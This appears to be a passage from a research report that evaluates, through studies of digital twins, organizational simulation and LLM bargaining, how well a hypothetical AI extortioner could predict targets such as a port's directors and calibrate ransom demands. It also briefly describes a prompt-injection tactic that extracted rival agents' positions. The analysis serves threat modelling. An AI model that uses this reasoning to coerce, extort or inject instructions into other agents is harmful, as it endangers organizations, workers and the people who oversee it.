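Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer as that person would on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. In the original version of the study, the model's answers matched people's own 85% as accurately as people matched themselves when they retook the survey two weeks later.

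The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, and its best twins also receive the person's answers to other survey questions. These twins matched the person's answer 72.8% of the time. Choosing the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the twins closed about two thirds of the gap between those two rates.

Another group found much less accuracy. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions each, including questions on personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Early digital twins, which simulated each person from these answers, reached 72% accuracy on questions the researchers had held back. That was 88% of the accuracy with which people's own earlier answers matched their later ones. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025),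 in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

To score accuracy, Peng and colleagues divided the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the answer scale, then subtracted the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. They also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers across people, which is high only if people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

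| What the model received | Park and colleagues: same answer as the person | Peng and colleagues: accuracy | Peng and colleagues: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Hours of answers | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.20 |

In the study by Peng and colleagues, the model's accuracy was 0.748, only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers scored. The difference between giving the model 500 answers and giving it only demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

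A model can have high accuracy but predict individuals poorly because most people answer most questions in much the same way. Suppose five directors rate their willingness to pay a ransom on a scale of 1 to 7, and their answers are 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6. A model that answers 4 for all of them has an average error of 0.8 and an accuracy of 87%, but it can't distinguish the director who will refuse from the one who will pay. A twin with a correlation of 0.20 is only a little better. If answers follow a bell curve, it puts a person on the correct side of the average about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

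The newer results from Park and colleagues partly contradict this. Their best twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no information about the person 64% of the time, so their answers reflected something specific to that person. Twins given only demographic facts agreed more with the generic simulation than with the person. A stronger model may explain some of the difference between the two studies, and the choice of questions probably matters too. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten, while Peng and colleagues tested the twins on subjects further from what they had been given.

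Few directors have written about how they would respond to an ultimatum, so an extortioner would also have to predict their response from records about other things. The nearest equivalent in the study by Park and colleagues is a set of five economic games played for real money, including one in which a player decides how much to send to a stranger who may keep it all. The interviews and surveys did not help the twins predict people's choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). The twins' choices were also closer than people's to the one that earns the most money. A twin with that bias might agree to a ransom that a real director would refuse out of resentment.

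An extortioner would rarely have a two-hour interview with its target, but it might not need that much text. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy for twins built from interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A director's mailbox contains far more words than the remaining transcript, though most of them may be about cargo. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict users' scores on personality questionnaires from text the users had written. In many set-ups, the predictions stayed close to what the models would have guessed for anybody. GPT-4 did best, on some traits. Current models are much stronger, so the result is a reason for caution about the method more than a measure of what is now possible.

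*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) distinguishes whether twins reproduce the average result of an experiment from whether they carry information about each respondent. Accurate averages could be enough for a gang with thousands of targets, but not for an AI that needs one particular port.

### Predicting what an organization will do

*Simulating Organized Group Behavior* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on organizations, using 8,052 decisions by 44 of them. The decisions of 35 organizations, including carmakers, broadcasters and universities, came from Wikipedia. Those of the other nine, all technology companies, came from reports on the news site TechCrunch between January 2025 and March 2026. A model read a description of the situation and a question about it, then predicted the organization's decision. The researchers used the first 70%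 of the decisions to build their predictions and the last 30% to test them.

A second model gave each prediction 100 points if it matched the real decision, 0 if it contradicted it, and 50 if it did neither. Predictions made without information about the organization's past averaged 61.5 on the Wikipedia cases and 78.5 on the technology companies. The best method turned past decisions into a tree of rules, such as how a company tends to react to regulators, and averaged 68.7 and 85.7, which is 7.2 points higher in both groups than without the history.

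A score of 68.7 could mean that as few as 37% of the predictions were right, if all the others were neutral, or as many as 69%, if none were. But the main experiments used a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

The organizations also changed their habits over time. On the later Wikipedia cases, rules that the researchers updated as new decisions came in scored 72.1, compared with 68.6 for rules they did not update. An extortioner would need live access to the records, rather than a snapshot, to make such updates.

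These records show what organizations did in public, but seldom what a board considered and rejected, or who objected. A model could do well when tested on them and still be unable to predict whether an insurer would let a company pay.

Committees that set interest rates are easier to test on, because their decisions are public and there are only a few possible outcomes. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the committee that sets rates at the US Federal Reserve. Its simulated members read economic data, debated and voted, and the system correctly predicted 93.75% of decisions in 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. But the committee left rates unchanged at nine of those meetings, and its members usually signal their intentions in advance, whereas a company facing extortion has reason to hide what it will do. The model may also have learned the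 outcomes in training.

Organizations can misjudge even their own capacity. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs and use an AI voice bot instead. The employees' union then reported that more calls were coming in, and in August the bank reversed the cuts and conceded that it still needed the staff. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) cites this case as the kind of mistake a rehearsal might prevent. The study asked ten models to forecast the effects of changes to simulated bank call centres, such as changes in staffing, opening hours or use of AI.

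On average, every model got the direction of each effect right, and the forecasts were far better than assuming that nothing would change. But all the models exaggerated several effects, overestimating the extra repeat calls a voice bot would cause by a factor of about five. That figure depends on Siddiqui and Perera's assumptions about voice bots, because their simulator is based on call records from 1999 to 2003, which include no voice bots. Siddiqui and Perera also had the models forecast 33 real organizational changes. The models that did best in the simulation tended to do best on those too, but a similar ranking does not show how accurate any of the forecasts were.

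Twins of individuals also exaggerate effects. When Park and colleagues repeated five psychology experiments with twins, even the best-informed twins exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. If the pattern extends to extortion, an AI would often correctly predict that a harsher threat or a lower price makes a target more likely to comply, but overestimate how much.

None of these tests measures whether a model can read an organization's messages and work out whose objection could stop a decision. The simulated companies that researchers use to test AI agents would be poorly suited to such a test. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that earlier ones consist of the systems and data each task needs, without the past operations and differing views among employees that a real company has. A model would therefore have no old disputes to find in them.

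### Performance on real office work

Designing a rehearsal is a research task, because someone has to decide whom to simulate, notice when the set-up is faulty and judge which results matter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. People graded the models' work by the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

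No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which would be a serious fault in an AI that had to judge its own simulations.

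*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to finish their answers. As a result, 22% of the runs returned nothing, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as a key finding about the models. The same mistake could easily happen in a rehearsal, where an AI that counted unfinished simulations as refusals would misjudge its target.

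The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Reading a port's accounts is mostly a clearly defined task, while deciding whether its director is bluffing takes judgement. Scores are also rising quickly. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch had already dropped one charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

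Results in simulated workplaces are similarly mixed. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the nine-hour workdays in one test, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Both tests measure whether a model can do an organization's work, but a model could do that well without being able to predict the decisions of the organization's leaders.

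### When several people have to agree

Suppose five people must all agree to a payment, and a twin that predicts "yes" is right 73% of the time. The 73% comes from the survey results, and twins might do better or worse on ransoms. If the twins predict that all five will agree, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five agree is 21%. If only three of the five need to agree, the chance that the payment goes through is 87%, because the twins can be wrong about two people and still be right about the outcome.

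The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same language model simulates all five people. In the extreme case, it is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them, and the payment then goes through 73% of the time under both rules. Shared errors make a unanimous decision easier to predict and a majority vote harder to predict. An extortioner often needs a unanimous decision, since an insurer, a lender or a regulator may each be able to block a payment alone.

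People also change their minds when they hear what others think. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) simulates this at the Federal Reserve by giving each member a leaning towards higher or lower rates and letting members revise their decisions after seeing those of others. A mistake about one influential person can then spread. If two colleagues usually follow the port's finance director, a simulation that gets her vote wrong will probably get theirs wrong too.

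Simulated groups may also agree too easily. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) put models in charge of a company whose departments gave conflicting advice, and listed excessive consensus-seeking among the models' main failures. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), an early simulation of officials handling an emergency, warned that the characters could grow more alike the longer a simulation ran. A simulated board might therefore settle a dispute that would keep the real board deadlocked past the extortioner's deadline.

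An extortioner can avoid some of these problems by simulating whole organizations instead of individuals. Zou and colleagues treat each organization as a single decision-maker with its own habits. This works best where decisions depend more on routine than on personality. For example, an insurer with a written rule on ransoms may be easier to predict than any of the people who apply it.

### A crisis without precedent

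Siddiqui and Perera could check their call-centre simulator because they had a second half-year of records from the same bank. Zou and colleagues kept only organizations with at least 100 recorded decisions. A port that has never received an ultimatum from an AI has no record of how it responds to one. An extortioner could therefore confirm that its simulated director answers routine email convincingly, but not whether it responds to threats as the real director would.

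Evidence about similar organizations could fill part of the gap. *MiniCorp* (2026), which simulates a whole company with GPT-5.6 Sol, compares its artificial customers with published research on how real markets respond. No comparable research exists on how ports respond to AI extortion. But Zou and colleagues found that organizations in the same field behave alike, and that what a model learns from some can improve its predictions about others that have fewer records. An AI that had already threatened thirty ports would have much more evidence about how the next one would respond, provided news of the earlier threats had not changed ports' behavior.

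Historical crises are hard to use as tests of a simulation because the model's training data may include what happened. A model that plays the German cabinet of 1922 has been trained on accounts of the later occupation of the Ruhr and the Lausanne conference. Removing names and dates may not help. Siddiqui and Perera cite research in which GPT-4o identified the company, quarter and year of an anonymized earnings call from very little context. *Frontier Autolab* (2026), which ran simulated firms through five decades of technological change, describes a subtler problem. Whoever writes a briefing for a past date chooses what to mention, and may include the facts that later turned out to matter. The study treats what its simulated firms did as evidence about the model, not about real companies.

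### Running the rehearsal many times

The best reply to the objections above is that an extortioner does not need to predict exactly what a target will do. It could run thousands of simulations with different people and circumstances, then choose a demand that succeeds in most of them. A modest demand can succeed even if the simulations contain a good deal of error.

The survey results allow a rough estimate of how much errors in simulations would affect an extortioner's success rate. In the study by Park and colleagues, the answers of the twins given the most information had 87% of the spread of real people's answers, and their averages were off by 0.16 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose simulations of many companies have the same faults and put the average company's limit at $5 million, when the real limits have a standard deviation of $2 million. A demand of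 about $2.1 million would succeed in 95% of simulations. If the simulated average is too high by 0.16 of a standard deviation, the same demand would succeed with about 90% of real companies. With the larger errors of twins given only demographic facts, a demand chosen the same way would succeed with about 80%.

Those would be good odds for most extortioners, but they depend on errors no larger than those in surveys. If the simulated companies were too compliant by a full standard deviation, the $2.1 million demand would succeed only 67% of the time. Running a million simulations instead of a thousand would make the 95% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct that bias.

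Choosing the demand with the highest estimated chance of success introduces another error. Suppose an AI compares 20 demands that would each succeed 70% of the time, and its estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 89%, because it belongs to the demand the AI overrated most. The AI could correct for this by trusting high estimates less, but it would need results from real targets to know how large its errors usually are.

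An AI extortioner can vary its simulations to account for uncertainty, but only for the uncertainties it thinks to include. It can add a hostile insurer to some runs and a strike to others. It can also add an unknown person with a veto to a fifth of the runs, which will lower the simulated success rate, but that fraction is a guess unless the extortioner has seen how often such people turn up.

Rehearsals would probably be most useful for identifying what to check. If a simulated port keeps failing for lack of railway wagons, the AI can look up the real wagons in the maintenance records. If it keeps failing because the simulated union secretary refuses to cooperate, the AI may find old disputes in the email that make a refusal more or less likely. But it has no record of the secretary's answer to this demand.

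## How well language models bargain when the other side's limit is hidden

Bargaining produces a target's actual answers to demands, which a simulation cannot do. Each offer or refusal is new evidence about the target's limit. Researchers have tested how well language models use such evidence, mostly by having them buy and sell ordinary goods.

### Learning a limit from refusals

Suppose someone selling a used bicycle thinks the most a buyer will pay (the buyer's reservation price) could be anything from $0 to $100. If the buyer accepts any price up to that limit, a few offers will narrow it down. For example, if the buyer refuses $80 and then $60 but accepts $50, the limit is between $50 and $60.

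A patient buyer who expects the price to keep falling will refuse even prices that are within the limit. Let *v* be the buyer's limit, *p* today's price and *p*′ the price the buyer expects next. Waiting shrinks the benefit of the purchase to a fraction *δ* of what it would have been. The buyer accepts today only if *v* − *p* ≥ *δ*(*v* − *p*′), which means

*v* ≥ (*p* − *δp*′)/(1 − *δ*).

Suppose a seller asks $60 and the buyer expects the next price to be $40. If waiting halves the buyer's benefit, the buyer accepts only with a limit of at least $80, so a refusal shows that the limit is below $80, not below $60. If waiting reduces the benefit by only a tenth, the buyer accepts only with a limit of at least $240. No buyer in the seller's range has a limit that high, so they all refuse and the seller learns nothing from the refusal.

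*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient human buyers also got lower prices. A company's refusals reveal more about its limit when its systems are locked than when it faces only the publication of its files, because locked systems put it under more pressure to settle. In either case, the company's statements about its limit add little, for the reason Fearon gives.

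### The MIT competition

The largest test of AI negotiators so far compared different instructions for a single small model from 2024, GPT-4o-mini. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people to each write instructions for an AI agent, which then negotiated against everyone else's agents. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and the terms of a job. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that the published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

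Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached agreement more often than colder agents but got less from their deals, while dominant agents got more. The agent with the best overall results worked through both sides' priorities before making an offer. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than most of its rivals.

One of the agents that claimed the most value got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message so that another model obeys them. Walsh notes that this would not work the same way on people, who would probably see that the request was inappropriate. The result is better evidence of GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses than of skill at inferring a hidden limit.

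The finding about warmth may not apply to extortion either. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side is much more powerful, because a party with very poor alternatives may keep talking to someone who treats it badly.

### Whether models find the limit

Early benchmarks such as NegotiationArena (2024) showed that language models could haggle at all. Bergemann and colleagues built a stricter test, in which five models bargained over products from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model was given its own limit and the product's past prices, but not the other side's limit, and had up to ten rounds. In a third of the 15,000 negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was no deal.

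OpenAI's o3 did best, capturing 77% of the available gain on average as a seller and closing 95.6% of possible deals. If a seller would accept as little as $100 and the buyer would pay up to $200, a 77% share means a price of $177. On that scale, o3 got $188 against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only $168 against another copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, kept the smallest share of the gain (24%), and closed the fewest deals.

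Bergemann and colleagues interpret these results as sellers discovering each buyer's limit through successive offers. That is plausible, but they measured prices, concessions and deals, not what the models believed about each other's limits. A seller that conceded slowly would get more from a hasty buyer even without estimating that buyer's limit.

The other side can also agree to a deal it can't afford. When no price suited both sides and o3 was the buyer, the seller still agreed to a loss in 5% of negotiations, and GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an AI agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500. A port's negotiator, human or AI, could likewise promise an extortioner something the port can't deliver.

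### When knowing the limit did not help

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that telling a model the other side's limit worsened its results, which suggests that ignorance of the limit is not its main handicap. They had copies of the same model bargain over ten cheap groceries, such as rice and soap, for up to six rounds. Sometimes each side knew only the range containing the other's limit, and sometimes one side knew the exact figure. The table gives the average share of the available gain that each side captured.

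| Model | Seller, when neither side knew | Seller, when it alone knew | Buyer, when neither side knew | Buyer, when it alone knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

All five models did worse in both roles when they alone knew the other side's limit. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the informed side instead conceded towards the less informed side's ambitious offers. These models evidently had trouble holding out for a price they knew the other side could pay, whereas BlackCat seems to have had no trouble doing so once Martino was informing it.

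Training may easily fix this weakness. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its profit as a buyer that knew the seller's limit. Afterwards, the price it paid in that situation fell by about 45% of the available gain. In situations where it knew less or the seller knew more, the price fell by only 12–31% of the available gain. Training therefore made the model a tougher bargainer in general. It may also have taught the model to use what it knew, but the evidence for this is weaker because the largest improvement came in the situation it had practised.

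Models have also failed to benefit from knowing what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The informed agents identified those priorities early and accurately in their reasoning. Yet when only the seller had a list of the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. Final agreements depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on what the two sides valued.

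Requiring the agents to name something to ask for in return for each concession did not make the final agreements more efficient. However, Cosentino and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models did exploit private information when bargaining over price alone. An AI could still learn from a port's email that the director cares most about keeping the regulator out and make poor use of that information.

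### Bluffs and pleas of poverty

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate each bargainer's honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. Bargainers that knew the other side's limit scored 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The bargainers they were trying to mislead scored 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. When neither side knew the other's limit, most credulity scores fell slightly below 2. The models were fairly wary, but least wary when the other side knew more than they did. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, so its ratings should be treated with some caution.

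A model may suspect a bluff and still be swayed by it. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model that can pay at most 60 units is buying from a seller who pleads hardship. The model first reasons that the appeal is probably a tactic and that it should ignore it, but when the seller begs for 50, it decides that the seller's emotional state suggests a true bottom line. One exchange does not show how often this happens. The agent that advised on the Israeli company's counter-offer had to make the same kind of judgement about a real company.

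Emotion can change the result of a negotiation without revealing either side's limit. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, told buyers and sellers built on five models to act out emotions while bargaining over 350 consumer products. Happy buyers reached a deal 28.9% of the time and angry ones 0.4%, although the instruction to be angry did not reduce what a buyer could spend. The buyer's emotion mainly affected whether talks ended in acceptance or rejection, so the result does not prove that sellers misread buyers. It does show that a seller could be badly wrong to treat an angry refusal as evidence that the buyer can't pay.

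A negotiator can also learn about the other side's limit by asking good questions. According to *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), active listening and empathetic questions made up 30% of people's strategies but less than 5% of any model's. Some of the models also invented rival offers, o4-mini most of all. These were small models, and larger ones may ask more questions.

### Stronger models, weaker models and people

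The best field trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. AI agents then traded on their behalf for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time. Two of them mixed Claude Opus 4.5 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and the stronger model gained at the weaker one's expense. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

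People who got worse deals barely noticed, and participants gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to its prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

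The employees carried out only the deals from a market where every agent was Opus, so the comparison with Haiku rests on sales that never took place. The agents were also trading among friendly colleagues. But a simulated market gave a similar result. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had models of differing strength bargain over real consumer products, and Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally strong.

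There is less evidence on how models fare against people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people played a bargaining game for money, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played from the same starting positions. The models captured 62% of the possible gain and the people 59%. But each group played only among itself, so neither had to work out the other's limits. According to a summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the models made cautious proposals that were usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Refusals narrow down a limit, so the cautious models probably learned less about how far the other players would go.

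Vaccaro and colleagues reported 1,550 negotiations between agents and 259 people in the MIT competition, but were still collecting data. Their early results cover how people felt about the agents, not who got the better deal.

### Predicting resolve in simulated nuclear crises

An extortioner also needs to predict how a target will react to threats, which shopping games do not test. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next move and then chose its own. The moves ranged from complete surrender (−95 points) to all-out nuclear war (1,000), with battlefield use of nuclear weapons starting at 450.

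The models often predicted well. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed.

The worst mistakes came in games with a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini once noted that an opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted a milder move than the one that followed. Payne concludes that the models could identify a danger but leave it out of their forecasts. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from the other games, so the deadline may not have caused all of the errors.

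A port might behave the same way, replying mildly for weeks and then suddenly calling the police on the last day. An AI that relied on the earlier replies to predict the port's behaviour would be most confident just before the port made that call.

Payne's games cannot show whether a model would recognize the point at which an opponent gives in, because no opponent ever gave in. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. After nuclear threats and attacks, opponents reduced their aggression only 25% of the time. Real governments sometimes yield, as the Soviet Union did over Cuba. Payne also cites research in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. An AI that rehearsed its threats on such models might conclude that no demand would ever work.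 It might expect almost any demand to work if it rehearsed on a simulated board that was too agreeable.

### When the limit moves during the talks

In nearly all the buying and selling tests, one negotiator has a limit that stays the same until the end. An institution's limit can change during the talks because it depends on people who are still arguing. Suppose an AI demands $6 million from the port and then $5 million, and the port refuses both. The AI concludes that the limit is below $5 million. On the ninth day of the stoppage, the port's lender drops its objection to a large payment, and the limit rises to $8 million. The AI's conclusion was correct at the time but is now out of date. If instead a regulator hears of the talks and forbids any payment, the limit falls to zero.

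In most of these tests, the buyers' only sensible reason to refuse is also that the price is too high. A port may refuse because it lacks the money, its insurer objects or its director is furious, and the refusal may not show which. An offer is just as hard to interpret. An offer of $3 million may be a compromise between a finance director who would pay $6 million and an insurer who would pay nothing, and it will change if either wins the argument.

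Haggling also suits money better than goods or services, because a seller can lower a price a dollar at a time, while a port either has a railway wagon that can carry a transformer or does not. Bargaining over several terms can in theory reveal more than bargaining over price alone. In the theoretical benchmark that *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses for supply contracts, two types of buyer open with different combinations of quantity and payment, so the first offer reveals the buyer's type. The car negotiations give reason to doubt that models would use such information well without further training.

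Newer models have since surpassed every model in these tests, and they may bargain much better. But greater general ability did not always help. Claude Opus 4.7 made no better use of a known limit than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and knowing a limit hurt the small Qwen model no more than it hurt the others. A test closer to the skill an extortioner needs would have the model bargain with a divided group whose members could change their minds and some of whom had a veto. After each refusal, the tester would ask the model what the group could now agree to and compare the answer with what the members said privately.
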